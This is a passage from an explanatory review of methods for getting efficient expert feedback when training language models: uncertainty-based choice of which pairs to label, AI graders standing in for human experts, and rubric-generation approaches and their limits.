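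Choosing pairs by uncertainty did help in the experiments by Asghari and colleagues. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses, and 100 small networks predicted which response in each pair would be preferred. The method then requested a label for the pair on which their predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, this meant comparing "positive" with "Neutral" instead of "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." A choice between two answers with the same meaning provides almost no information, so avoiding such pairs saves many labels. A detailed critique of even a randomly chosen story is usually informative, which may explain why selection made less difference in Ye and Benton's work.

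Choosing which mathematics problems to label also helped in some experiments with known answers. But choosing by uncertainty alone can select outputs for labeling that a good policy would never produce. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) therefore combines uncertainty with an estimate of whether a situation leads to high rewards. Its method needed fewer labels than competing selection rules, but it was designed for reinforcement learning on fixed datasets, not for language models.

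### Would it work with human experts?

The main limitation of Ye and Benton's results is that a language model, Opus 4.1, played the expert. Its scores varied by 4 to 5 points when it graded the same story again, but it could write thousands of detailed critiques. A group of people would probably disagree more and write less. Haiku and Opus also come from the same company, so Opus's judgments may be easier for Haiku to imitate than a person's.

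Even the reduced budgets would take human reviewers a long time. If each research plan took half an hour to review, the smallest first batch of 3,000 reviews would take 1,500 hours.

*ConRub-Med* (2026) uses human expertise more sparingly. Three language models propose criteria for grading medical answers, and a fourth keeps those that all three support. Two medical experts, who didn't know which method had produced which criteria, rated the retained criteria as more clinically relevant than those from a single model. The experts evaluated these proxy criteria but gave no feedback during training.

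*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses text that experts have already written. A model learns to write rubrics that separate this text from the policy's current outputs, and the process repeats until that model finds no clear difference. This updates the rubrics as the policy changes, without new expert reviews. However, the rubrics may still favor the model whose outputs helped shape them, and another language model does the grading.

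In HERO, the image method that learned from 512 ratings, people gave feedback between training rounds, but each run covered a single prompt. To find out which timing works better, researchers could compare two runs that use the same number of human expert reviews, collecting them all before training in one run and over several rounds in the other, and have different experts judge the results.
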